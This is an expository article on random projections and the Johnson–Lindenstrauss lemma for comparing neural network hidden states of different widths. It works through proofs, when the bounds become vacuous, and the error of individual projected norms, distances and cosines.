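# Random projections for comparing neural networks of different width: what they preserve for single items and for populations

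## Hidden states, width and the idea of a random projection

A random projection multiplies a vector of d numbers by a random matrix to produce a vector of k numbers, where k is usually much smaller than d. It approximately preserves lengths and distances, and the guarantee people cite for this is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984). The method began in pure mathematics and spread to similarity search, clustering and numerical computing. Researchers now also use it to compare neural networks of different sizes, by projecting their vectors to the same number of entries.

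A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each neuron in a layer produces a number called its activation. The hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer for one item. In a language model, the item is usually a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The width, d, is the number of coordinates in a hidden state. GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 768, and the ten models in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) have widths between 768 and 5,120.

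### Why two networks' states do not subtract

Suppose two networks, one of width 768 and the other of width 4,096, have read the same token. Their hidden states can't be subtracted, because the shorter vector has no entries past coordinate 768. Padding it with zeros would make subtraction possible, but the first neuron of one network would still have no particular relation to the first neuron of the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of comparison methods, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that researchers normally treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary.

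Suppose a layer has two neurons and its hidden state for some token is (3, 4). If we swap the neurons' numbering and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function, but the hidden state becomes (4, 3). Subtracting the old state from the new one gives (1, −1), a difference that comes only from the labelling. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) extend this point to rotations. They argue that if the initial weights favour no direction, training with rotated activations yields the same distribution of outcomes as training without the rotation. So the axes of two networks are unrelated even when the networks have the same width, and a difference in width only makes the problem more obvious.

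### The quantities that people measure

Most measurements of hidden states use lengths and angles within one network rather than individual axes. Now let x = (3, 4) and y = (4, 3) be the hidden states of two tokens in the same network.

The norm of x is its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its squared norm is 25. The distance between x and y is the norm of their difference, which is √2, or about 1.41. Their inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing the inner product by both norms gives the cosine, 24/25 = 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Renumbering the neurons in the same way for both vectors does not change any of these values.

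The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between all pairs of items within one network. For x and y, its rows are (25, 24) and (24, 25). Its size depends on the number of items, not the width, so two networks that read the same n tokens both have an n × n Gram matrix. Kornblith and colleagues compare networks of different width by comparing their Gram matrices.

Covariance describes how a whole set of items spreads out. For example, the four items (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a mean of zero. The first coordinate has variance (4 + 4)/4 = 2 and the second has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The covariance between the two coordinates is the average of their products, which is zero because every item has a zero in one of its coordinates. The covariance matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), and its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is the total variance, 2.5.

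The effective rank, r, which some papers call the participation ratio, is the squared trace of the covariance matrix divided by the trace of its square:

r = (2 + 0.5)² / (2² + 0.5²) = 6.25 / 4.25 ≈ 1.47.

If the variances were equal, r would be 2, and if one coordinate had all the variance, r would be 1. So r is roughly the number of directions that share the variance, and it can be far below the width.

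### The procedure

A seeded random projection takes five steps:

1. Choose the projection dimension k.
2. Choose a seed, the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, and record it.
3. From the seed, generate a matrix R with d rows and k columns. Widths of 768 and 4,096 call for two matrices of different shape.
4. Multiply every hidden state h, written as a row, by R. The result z = hR has k coordinates.
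5. Keep the projected vectors and discard the originals.

Both networks now have vectors of length k, which permits subtraction as arithmetic without yet making the two sets of axes correspond.

Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *LOCKR*, use random projections to study language models that write by repeatedly revising a draft. They train a classifier to detect from hidden states when the draft has settled early on a wrong answer. They project each hidden state to k = 128 dimensions, with a separate matrix for each layer. They seed each layer's random number generator with a single seed for the whole run plus an offset that depends on the layer, and they record the run's seed in the stored file's metadata. They fixed this seed before training the classifier and never selected it by performance on validation or test data, a sensible precaution against keeping a seed that scored well by luck. For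 each answer they project 256 hidden states (4 moments in the revision × 4 layers × 2 sets of tokens × 8 positions in each set) and store 256 × 128 = 32,768 numbers, after which the raw states are no longer needed for the classifier.

A researcher can regenerate R from the seed with the same generator software, but cannot recover the hidden states from R and the projections. With k = 256 and d = 4,096, the equation z = hR gives 256 constraints on 4,096 unknowns, so a researcher who later wants a measurement that the projection does not preserve must run the network again.

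### Right on average, wrong for most seeds

Take x = (3, 4) again and project it to a single coordinate with a matrix of two random signs. There are four equally likely matrices:

| Signs | Projected value | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 7 | 49 |
| +, − | −1 | 1 |
| −, + | 1 | 1 |
| −, − | −7 | 49 |

The squares average to 25, the squared norm of x, although no single matrix gives 25. With k = 2 and signs divided by √2, the projected squared norm is the mean of two independent draws from the last column. It equals 49 a quarter of the time, 25 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so it also averages 25.

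A random projection to k coordinates preserves the squared norm on average whenever the matrix entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/k. Squaring a projected coordinate produces terms that contain the square of one entry and cross terms that contain the product of two different entries. The cross terms average to zero because the entries are independent and have mean zero. Because each entry has variance 1/k, the remaining terms in each coordinate average to 1/k of the squared norm, and the k coordinates add up to the full squared norm on average.

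Distances behave in the same way because the map is linear, which means the difference between two projected vectors is the projection of their difference. For x and y the difference is (−1, 1), with squared length 2. Projecting it to one coordinate with random signs gives a squared length of 0 or 4 with equal chance, so two distinct tokens land on the same point for half of the seeds.

These averages are taken over seeds. A study that stores only one projection cannot average out the error of that draw. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of image models, computes its baseline by drawing 20 random matrices, repeating the measurement with each and averaging the results. This requires computing 20 projections and having access to the original vectors.

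### Kinds of random matrix

In a Gaussian projection, the entries of R are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance 1/k. *ABLE* (2026) uses a Gaussian projection in its method, which represents each language model by one long vector and maps the distances between models. Gaussian projections are the simplest kind to analyze, because rotating the data doesn't change the distribution of the projected result. The columns of R are only roughly perpendicular to one another, so R is not a projection in the strict geometric sense, though it is still called one.

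A random-sign matrix has entries of +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. Each entry again has variance 1/k and takes one bit to store. Zhao and colleagues use random signs.

Sparse matrices reduce computation by setting most entries to zero. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021) credits the best-known version to Dimitris Achlioptas. Each entry is zero with probability 2/3, which removes two thirds of the multiplications, and +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each. Multiplying the entries by √(3/k) restores their variance to 1/k. Later constructions are even sparser, but they have difficulty with vectors that have nearly all their length in a few coordinates.

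An orthonormal projection starts from a Gaussian matrix and applies QR decomposition, which replaces the columns with perpendicular vectors of length one. The new columns span a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace. This is William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss's original construction, and it needs rescaling by √(d/k) because a random subspace keeps only k/d of a squared length on average. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* reports that in GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, random 128-dimensional subspaces kept about 0.169 of the squared length of differences between hidden states, averaged over ten draws. The expected fraction is 128/768, or 0.167.

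The scaling factor is easy to forget, but it matters when comparing networks of different width. At k = 256, an unscaled orthonormal projection shrinks squared norms to 1/3 in a network of width 768 and to 1/16 in one of width 4,096. Two networks with equal squared norms before projection would therefore differ by a factor of more than five after it, only because their widths differ. Omitting the factor does less harm within a single network. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) applies one unscaled matrix with k = 64 to every layer of a model to rank the layers, and squared norms in every layer shrink by the same factor on average.

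### Why project at all

In this example, two language models of widths 768 and 4,096 read the same 10,000 tokens, and both models' hidden states are projected to 256 dimensions. We assume that the hidden states have an effective rank of 50 in each model, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic rather than measured from any model.

The simplest reason to project is to save storage. For these tokens, projection reduces the output of one layer of the wider model from 40.96 million numbers to 2.56 million, a sixteenth of the original. For the narrower model, the saving is only threefold. The saving grows with the length of the original vectors. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) projects changes in a network's parameters instead of its hidden states, and proposes storing about 200 numbers per checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters. A matrix R for vectors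 of that length would be enormous, so the method generates its rows as needed from a seeded random number generator instead of storing the whole matrix.

Projection also reduces computation, since many algorithms slow down as the number of coordinates rises. A covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries at width 4,096, compared with 32,896 at k = 256. Having fewer entries also makes calculations more numerically stable for the same number of tokens. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* gives less computation and numerical stability as its reasons for projecting.

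Some statistics depend on the number of coordinates, which makes them hard to compare across models of different width. Effective rank cannot exceed the width, so its maximum is 768 in one model and 4,096 in the other. In a more extreme case, Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure which ignores all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once the width reaches the number of items. The wider model would have this problem with 4,000 tokens instead of 10,000, and projecting to 256 coordinates would avoid it.

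Lastly, some tools accept only inputs of a fixed size. The classifier of Zhao and colleagues reads vectors of 128 numbers, and they give two practical purposes for their projection, storage and a common width across model families. Several similarity measures also require two representations of equal dimension. Klabunde and colleagues list two standard remedies, padding with zeros and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) uses both. PCA directions are computed from the data, so they change with each new collection of tokens. A random matrix is "data-oblivious", a term used in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023), a monograph on such methods. An analyst can fix the matrix before collecting any tokens and apply it unchanged to every later collection.

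### Single items and populations

An analyst may want two kinds of measurement from the projected vectors, those of single items and those of populations. A single-item measurement comes from one item, pair, direction or neuron. Examples are the norm of the hidden state at token 4,217 and the cosine between the states of two particular tokens. Measuring one neuron is an extreme case, because each coordinate of the projected vector z mixes all 768 or 4,096 activations, so no coordinate corresponds to that neuron.

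A population statistic is computed from many items together, like the mean squared norm over all 10,000 tokens or the total variance. Errors that differ from token to token can cancel in such averages. But all the tokens of a network pass through the same R, so their errors are not independent, and how far they cancel depends on how many directions the hidden states occupy.

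## What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees, and when the bound is vacuous

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bounds the errors of all pairs of items at once, even though every item passes through the same matrix R. Take n points with d coordinates each and choose a distortion ε between 0 and 1. The lemma guarantees that some map f into k dimensions satisfies

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

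for every pair of points x and y. Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two points, and k needs to be no larger than a constant times ln n / ε². With ε = 0.2, a squared distance of 100 comes out between 80 and 120. For hidden states, the points are the states of n tokens in one network and the map is f(h) = hR. Adding the zero vector as an extra point extends the guarantee to norms, because the norm of h is its distance from zero.

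### The 1984 paper

Johnson and Lindenstrauss (1984) first used the lemma in *Extensions of Lipschitz Mappings into a Hilbert Space* to solve a problem about Lipschitz functions, which stretch distances by at most some fixed factor. They asked how much this factor has to grow when we know a vector-valued function at only n points of a space and extend it to the whole space. They proved that multiplying it by a constant times √(log n) is always enough, as Marcus and Pisier had conjectured.

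Johnson and Lindenstrauss's proof first maps the n output vectors into k dimensions, with k proportional to log n. This loses little because the map nearly preserves distances. The proof then extends the k coordinates one at a time, which can increase the Lipschitz constant by a factor of up to √k, and maps the result back. This √k is the source of the √(log n) in the theorem. They used an orthonormal projection for the map and left the constant in front of log n unspecified. Later authors worked out the constant and found simpler proofs.

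### Proof for a Gaussian projection

The proof derives the exact distribution of one projected squared length, bounds the chance that it is far from the original squared length, and adds up those chances over all pairs.

Let u be the difference between two hidden states divided by its length, so that u has length 1. Coordinate j of uR is the sum u₁R₁ⱼ + u₂R₂ⱼ + … + u_dR_dⱼ. A sum of independent normal draws is also normal and the variances add, so this coordinate has mean zero and variance (u₁² + … + u_d²)/k = 1/k. Different coordinates use different columns of R, so they are independent. The squared length of uR is therefore a sum of k squared standard normal draws, divided by k. The sum follows the chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, written χ²ₖ, which has mean k. The projected squared length thus has exactly the distribution χ²ₖ/k for every fixed unit vector u. *The Sharp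 Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) uses this fact as a point of comparison for a newer method.

The distribution of the relative error does not depend on the width d, because d enters only through the sum u₁² + … + u_d², which is 1 for any unit vector. The relative error therefore has the same distribution for a difference between two states of width 4,096 as for one of width 768.

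Next we bound the chance that the squared length comes out above 1 + ε. If g is a standard normal draw, the average of exp(tg²) is 1/√(1 − 2t) for any t between 0 and 1/2. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a positive quantity reaches some level to its average divided by that level. Applied to exp(tχ²ₖ), it gives

P(χ²ₖ ≥ (1 + ε)k) ≤ (1 − 2t)^(−k/2) × exp(−t(1 + ε)k).

The right side is smallest at t = ε/(2(1 + ε)), where it equals exp(−(k/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))). Since ln(1 + ε) is at most ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3, the chance is at most

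exp(−(k/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)).

The same steps show that a squared length falls below 1 − ε with probability at most exp(−kε²/4), an even smaller bound. With k = 256 and ε = 0.3, the two probabilities add up to less than 2%.

The last step covers all pairs with a union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This holds whether or not the events are independent, so it doesn't matter that all the tokens share one R. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a chance of at most 1/n² of coming out too long and at most 1/n² of coming out too short, the chances add up to at most

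n(n − 1)/2 × 2/n² = 1 − 1/n.

Because this is less than 1, at least one matrix must keep every pair within the limits. The upper tail falls to 1/n² when

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

Dasgupta and Gupta (2003) give this condition in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*. They prove it for an orthonormal projection by deriving an inequality that contains d, then replacing it with a simpler one that does not. They report that Achlioptas obtained the same condition for matrices of random signs. An earlier proof by Frankl and Maehara required about an eighth more dimensions.

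The required k grows with the logarithm of the number of points, n, because each pair's chance of failure shrinks exponentially as k grows, while the number of pairs grows only as the square of n. Going from 10,000 tokens to a million multiplies the number of pairs by 10,000 but raises the required k by half. The required k is more sensitive to ε, and halving a small ε roughly quadruples it.

### What one seed gets

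The condition guarantees that a successful matrix exists, but not that a single draw is likely to produce one. In the union bound above, the chance of failure is at most 1 − 1/n, so the proof guarantees only that a single draw succeeds with probability at least 1/n, or 1 in 10,000 for the running example. Dasgupta and Gupta suggest repeating the draw a number of times proportional to n to find a matrix that succeeds. This requires checking each draw against the original points, which a researcher who records one seed and discards the hidden states cannot do.

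For one draw it is more useful to fix the chance of failure in advance. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, stress that two different statements often share the lemma's name. The lemma itself is about a set of points and the existence of a good map. The distributional version is about a single fixed vector, and it limits the chance that a randomly drawn map distorts that vector's length by more than ε. Applying the distributional version to a list of m vectors, with a total failure chance of at most δ, requires

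k ≥ 2 ln(2m/δ) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

At k = 256 and a success rate of at least 99%, the smallest distortion this formula guarantees depends heavily on how many vectors are on the list:

| What one draw must preserve | Number of vectors | Guaranteed ε at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| The distance of one pair chosen in advance | 1 | 0.33 |
| The norms of all 10,000 hidden states | 10,000 | 0.62 |
| All pairwise distances | 49,995,000 | none below 1 |

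The guarantee for one pair applies only if the pair is chosen in advance. An analyst who searches the projected distances for the most surprising pair has in effect looked at all of them, so the guarantee no longer applies. The seed must also be independent of the data, because every matrix R maps some nonzero vectors to zero. At width 4,096 and k = 256, these vectors fill a subspace of at least 3,840 dimensions. The lemma still holds because the number of points is finite and R is drawn without reference to them.

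### The required dimension for 10,000 tokens

The rest of this section uses Dasgupta and Gupta's condition, which is the usual form of the bound. The machine learning library scikit-learn implements the same formula and explains it in scikit-learn's *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound for embedding with random projections*. For n = 10,000, the numerator 4 ln n is about 36.84, and the required dimensions are:

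| ε | Required k | Against width 768 | Against width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,895 | larger | larger |
| 0.2 | 2,126 | larger | smaller |
| 0.3 | 1,024 | larger | smaller |
| 0.5 | 443 | smaller | smaller |

We can also solve the formula for ε given k. At k = 256 it guarantees an ε of about 0.77, so a true squared distance of 100 may come out anywhere between 23 and 177, and the unsquared distance of 10 anywhere between 4.8 and 13.3.

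A bound is vacuous when it is true but rules out no outcome of interest, or when it requires k to be at least d. The formula can become vacuous in three ways, which need different responses.

### No available distortion

The denominator ε²/2 − ε³/3 grows with ε and reaches 1/6 at ε = 1. The required k therefore never falls below 24 ln n, which is about 221 for 10,000 tokens. With fewer dimensions than that, no ε below 1 satisfies the bound. At ε = 1 the lower inequality only requires the projected squared distance to be at least zero, which is always true, so two very different hidden states could land on the same point.

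The rule k > 24 ln n also limits how many points the lemma covers at a given projection dimension k. The limit is about 42,900 points at k = 256, but only 207 at k = 128 and 14 at k = 64. Zhao and colleagues project to 128 dimensions, and each answer contributes 64 hidden states per layer, so the states of four answers already exceed the limit. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* uses k = 64, so 15 tokens are too many. In both cases, the lemma cannot support a claim that the projection preserved all pairwise distances. Accuracy on new examples can still show that a classifier works on projected states, because that evidence does not depend on the lemma.

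The options are to raise k or to accept a guarantee that doesn't cover all pairs, as in the first two rows of the table for a single draw.

### A required dimension above the width

At ε = 0.1 the formula requires 7,895 dimensions, more than either model has. The guarantee still holds, but it is vacuous because the identity map preserves all distances exactly with only 768 or 4,096 dimensions. Dasgupta and Gupta call the theorem trivial when the original dimension d is no larger than the target dimension k.

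The smallest ε at which the formula permits any reduction in dimension depends on the model's width. With 10,000 tokens, it is about 0.35 for the model of width 768 and 0.14 for the model of width 4,096. The narrower model sets the limit when the two are compared, because a shared projection reduces the dimension of both models' vectors only if k is below 768. At any such k, the formula guarantees nothing better than about 0.35 for either model. The wider model alone could be projected with ε = 0.2 at k = 2,126, but that projection would increase the dimension of the narrower model's vectors.

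scikit-learn gives a smaller example with 300 images of handwritten digits, each described by 64 pixel values. Its documentation says that random projection "does not make sense" for this dataset because the lemma would require several thousand dimensions. In fact the formula requires more than 136 dimensions for 300 points even as ε approaches 1, so it can never justify reducing vectors of length 64.

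### An allowed error larger than the difference

A guarantee may be available at an acceptable k and still allow errors larger than the difference an analyst wants to detect. Suppose the squared distance from token A to token B is 100 and from A to C is 120, and the analyst wants to know which of B and C is closer to A. Sao (2026), in *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry*, gives the exact condition. If D₁ is the smaller squared distance and D₂ the larger, a relative-error bound of ε guarantees their order if and only if

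(D₂ − D₁)/(D₁ + D₂) > ε.

In the worst case the bound allows, projection stretches the smaller squared distance to (1 + ε)D₁ and shrinks the larger to (1 − ε)D₂. Their order then stays the same exactly when (1 + ε)D₁ < (1 − ε)D₂, which rearranges to the condition (D₂ − D₁)/(D₂ + D₁) > ε. In the example, the left side of this condition is 20/220, or about 0.091, so guaranteeing the order for 10,000 tokens would take more than 9,490 dimensions. At k = 256, the larger squared distance would have to be more than seven times the smaller one for the formula to guarantee the order.

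Sao calculates that the squared distance between two points drawn independently from a normal distribution has a standard deviation of √(2/r) times its mean, where r is the effective rank. With r = 50, as we assumed for both models, the standard deviation is 20% of the mean. The lemma's distortion bound of 0.77 at k = 256 is almost four times as large.

If one pair has a squared distance of 80 and another 120, one standard deviation below and above the mean, the condition requires ε to be below 40/200 = 0.2. That takes about 2,126 dimensions, nearly three times the width of the smaller model. If the states of the wider model were spread equally over all 4,096 directions, the standard deviation would be only 2.2% of the mean, and an ε of that size would require about 153,000 dimensions. Sao notes that, in general, matching ε to the natural variation takes a number of dimensions proportional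 to r ln n, which exceeds the width for evenly spread data. Real hidden states don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so 20% is only a rough figure.

The same problem arises sooner for inner products, because the lemma's error is relative to squared lengths, and an inner product can be close to zero while the lengths are large. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, show how the distance guarantee extends to inner products. Twice the inner product equals ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − ‖x − y‖², and each of the three terms may be off by a fraction ε. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, these errors add up to at most 4ε, so the inner product may change by up to 2ε. At ε = 0.77, the projected inner product may be anywhere between −1.54 and 1.54, although the inner product of two unit vectors always lies between −1 and 1. This calculation gives no information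 about whether the two hidden states are perpendicular, parallel or opposite.

Increasing k helps with such comparisons only until k reaches the width. Beyond that, the analyst has to compare items that differ more or find evidence other than the lemma. A map can also satisfy the bound without preserving the differences between pairs. The next section describes Sao's extreme counterexample.

### Whether a better bound is possible

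Mathematicians have proved that the lemma cannot be made much stronger in the general case. Johnson and Lindenstrauss already showed that k must grow at least as fast as log n. If n vectors of length 1 are all perpendicular to each other, they are all √2 apart, and a good map must keep them well separated. By their count, a ball of radius 2 in k dimensions has room for at most 4^k points that are at least 1 apart. For 10,000 points this requires only 7 dimensions, which left a wide gap between this lower bound and the number of dimensions the lemma guarantees is enough.

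Alon narrowed the gap by considering how k depends on ε. If a map keeps the distances among the perpendicular vectors and the zero vector within ε, the Gram matrix of the projected vectors has diagonal entries close to 1 and all other entries close to 0. The rank of this matrix (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most k, because the projected vectors have k coordinates. *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank* (Alon, 2009) proves a lower bound on the rank of any matrix whose diagonal entries are much larger than the others, and therefore on k. It follows, as Larsen and Nelson (2014) report, that k must be at least a constant times the smaller of n and ln n / (ε² ln(1/ε)). This falls short of the lemma by a factor of ln(1/ε).

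Part of that shortfall came from the set of points itself. Larsen and Nelson point out in the same paper that error-correcting codes can place perpendicular vectors in fewer dimensions than the lemma requires when ε is very small. They therefore combined the perpendicular vectors with about n³ random ones in n dimensions, and proved that any linear map of this larger set needs a constant times ln n / ε² dimensions, or n if that is smaller.

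Their 2016 paper extended the result to all maps, linear or not. The proof uses a large family of point sets. Each set contains the standard basis vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and many unit vectors that have entries of 16ε on some subset of 1/(256ε²) coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The inner product of such a vector with a basis vector is 16ε if the basis vector's coordinate is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. A map with distortion ε changes each inner product by at most 4ε, so anyone who has the projected points can recover all the subsets. Larsen and Nelson show that the projected points can be recorded in a number of bits proportional to nk. The subsets contain an amount of information proportional to n ln n / ε², so k must be at least proportional to ln n / ε². When there are more points than dimensions, the theorem applies for distortions above roughly √(log₂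 n)/√d, which is about 0.13 at width 768 and 0.06 at width 4,096.

For smaller ε the best possible dimension is slightly lower. Jain proves that a constant times ln(2 + ε²n)/ε² dimensions are enough for any set of n points, which matches a lower bound by Alon and Klartag and settles a conjecture of Larsen and Nelson. For 10,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the logarithm falls from 9.2 to 4.6. A matrix regenerated from a recorded seed doesn't get this improvement, because Jain's construction depends on the points. It starts with the differences between them and repeatedly halves the dimension, adjusting the matrix so that none of those differences changes much. A new collection of tokens would need a new matrix. For matrices drawn independently of the points, Larsen and Nelson cite earlier proofs that the original order, ln n / ε², is the best possible.

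All these lower bounds show that some specially constructed sets of points are hard. They are no evidence that the hidden states of a language model form such a set. If 10,000 hidden states lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, their coordinates in that subspace would preserve every distance with k = 50 and no error. An effective rank of 50 is a weaker property, since the states may still vary a little in every other direction, but it shows how far real data can be from the worst case. The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, so they establish how k must grow with n and ε but cannot show that 256 dimensions are too few for a particular set of 10,000 tokens.

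### A vacuous bound is not a large error

Using as many dimensions as the formula requires is sufficient for a small error but not necessary, so the distances in a study that used 256 dimensions may not be badly distorted even if the formula requires 2,126.

Several steps in the proof loosen the bound, including the replacement of ln(1 + ε) with a polynomial. Keeping the logarithm tightens the bound without changing the projected vectors. For a Gaussian projection, the same argument then guarantees an ε of about 0.64 at k = 256 instead of 0.77, and the smallest k that guarantees an ε below 1 falls from about 221 to about 120.

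The union bound loosens the guarantee further. It adds up the failure probabilities of 49,995,000 pairs as if no two pairs ever failed in the same draw, and it counts a draw as a failure if even one pair falls outside the limits. At k = 256 and ε = 0.3 the sum is about a million, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The same calculation does show that, averaged over seeds, fewer than 2% of the pairs fall outside the 30% limits. It therefore gives no guarantee for a study that needs every pair to be accurate, but it is useful for one that can tolerate a small fraction of inaccurate pairs.

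scikit-learn's documentation includes a direct measurement. It projects 300 text documents, each described by 130,107 word-frequency features, with a very sparse random matrix, and divides every projected squared distance by the original. A perfect projection would give a ratio of 1 for every pair. The last column below shows what the formula would guarantee at the same k for a Gaussian projection.

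| k | Mean ratio | Standard deviation across pairs | ε from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The guaranteed distortion ε is more than twice the standard deviation in every row, so using ε as an estimate of the usual error would overstate it more than twofold. The standard deviation describes ordinary pairs, while ε covers the worst one. Each row comes from a single random matrix.

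A vacuous bound leaves open whether the error is large or small. A researcher who still has the original hidden states can find the error by computing the same ratios for a sample of pairs. Without those states, one can still use the chi-square law from the first step of the proof, which gives the whole distribution of the error for a single pair instead of a limit on it.

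## How large the error of a single projected measurement is

For a Gaussian projection, we can calculate the typical error of one measurement instead of bounding the worst one. The proof of the lemma showed that the ratio of a projected squared length to the true squared length is the mean of k squared standard normal draws. One squared draw has mean 1 and variance 2, because the fourth power of a standard normal draw averages 3, and 3 − 1² = 2. The mean of k independent squared draws therefore has variance 2/k, so a projected squared norm or squared distance has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k).

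| k | Error of a squared length | Error of the length itself |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| 256 | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| 1,024 | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The errors in the last column are about half those in the middle one because squaring a number doubles a small relative error. Halving either error takes four times as many dimensions. At k = 256, a true squared distance of 100 comes out between 83 and 118 for 95% of seeds. The lemma's formula, which has to cover every pair among 10,000 tokens, gave a range of 23 to 177.

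Even a bound for a single pair overstates the risk. In *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) use a fixed Gaussian matrix to turn images from simple games into vectors of the length that a language model accepts. They justify this with the single-pair bound from the lemma's proof, doubled to cover errors in both directions. The bound needs matrix entries with variance 1/k, but the variance printed in the paper is too large by a factor equal to the length of the image vector. For k = 256 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 22%, while the actual probability, calculated from the chi-square distribution, is 2.4%.

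### Comparing two norms

Suppose token 4,217 has hidden states with the same squared norm in both models of the running example. Each model has its own random matrix, and if the two matrices are independent, so are the errors. The relative difference between the projected squared norms then has a standard deviation of √(4/k), or 12.5% at k = 256. A 10% difference would therefore be no reason to think the models differ on this token.

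Comparisons within one network can be more accurate, because all its tokens pass through the same R. The correlation between the errors of two projected squared norms is the squared cosine of the angle between the hidden states. When the states are perpendicular, the correlation is zero and the standard deviation of the difference is again 12.5%. When the cosine is 0.96, as in the earlier example of (3, 4) and (4, 3), most of the error is common to both norms and the standard deviation falls to 3.5%.

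### Other kinds of matrix

An orthonormal projection is slightly more accurate than a Gaussian one. Sao gives the variance of its relative error as 2(d − k)/(k(d + 2)), which is close to 2/k when k is far below the width and reaches zero at k = d. At k = 256 the error is 8.6% for width 4,096 and 7.2% for width 768, compared with 8.8% for a Gaussian projection. Both projections discard the same number of directions, but the Gaussian one also distorts those it keeps, because its columns are only roughly perpendicular and have slightly unequal lengths.

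For matrices with independent entries, the variance is (2 + (κ − 3)Σuᵢ⁴)/k, where the uᵢ are the coordinates of the original vector after scaling it to length 1, and κ is the average fourth power of an entry divided by the square of its variance. κ is 3 for normal entries and also for Achlioptas's matrices with two thirds zeros, so both have the same error. For random signs κ is 1, which makes the error a little smaller. For very sparse matrices κ can be in the hundreds, and Σuᵢ⁴ is large when a few coordinates hold most of the length. The scikit-learn measurement on text documents used a very sparse matrix, and word-frequency vectors have most of their length in a few coordinates. This probably explains why the spread was 17% at k = 300, twice the 8.2% that the Gaussian formula gives.

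### Inner products and cosines

Let a and b be the jth coordinates of the projected vectors xR and yR. For a Gaussian projection they are jointly normal with mean zero, variances ‖x‖²/k and ‖y‖²/k, and covariance (x·y)/k. The product of two such variables has a variance equal to the product of their variances plus the square of their covariance. Adding up k independent coordinates gives

Var(xR · yR) = (‖x‖²‖y‖² + (x·y)²)/k.

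*Asymmetric Random Projections* (2019) also gives this expression as an upper bound for standard random projections. The first term of the expression contains only the lengths of the two vectors, so the noise remains even when their inner product is zero.

*Node Similarities under Random Projections* (Tadić, Becker and Neville, 2024) shows how large this error can be for graphs. Each node has a vector with a 1 for every node it links to, so the inner product of two such vectors is the number of neighbours the nodes share. In one example, a node with ten million links and a node with ten links share a single neighbour. The true inner product is 1, but the product of the two vectors' lengths is √10,000,000 × √10 = 10,000. At k = 256, the standard deviation of the projected inner product is 10,000/√256 = 625.

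Tadić and colleagues recommend the cosine instead. Dividing by the projected lengths gives every pair the same scale of error, so a long vector no longer ranks at the top merely because its noise is large. The estimate is still too noisy for this pair. Its true cosine is 0.0001, and the noise in the cosine at k = 256 is 625 times that.

How accurate a cosine is depends on its true value and on the formula that the analyst uses. Li (2018), in *Sign-Full Random Projections*, compares three methods. The simplest scales the original vectors to length 1 and takes the inner product of their projections, with standard deviation √((1 + ρ²)/k) for a true cosine ρ. The usual one divides by the projected lengths, which changes the standard deviation to about (1 − ρ²)/√k. The third is the maximum likelihood estimate, which uses the true lengths and requires solving a cubic equation. For large k it attains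 the smallest possible standard deviation, (1 − ρ²)/√(k(1 + ρ²)). At k = 256 these formulas give:

| True cosine | Inner product only | Divided by projected lengths | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.084 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 0.96 | 0.087 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The simplest method is least accurate for identical vectors, which Li calls disappointing. When the cosine is above about 0.59, it is less accurate than keeping only the signs of the projected coordinates, one bit each, and estimating the cosine from how often they agree. The usual method has no error for vectors that point in exactly the same direction, because a linear map keeps them parallel.

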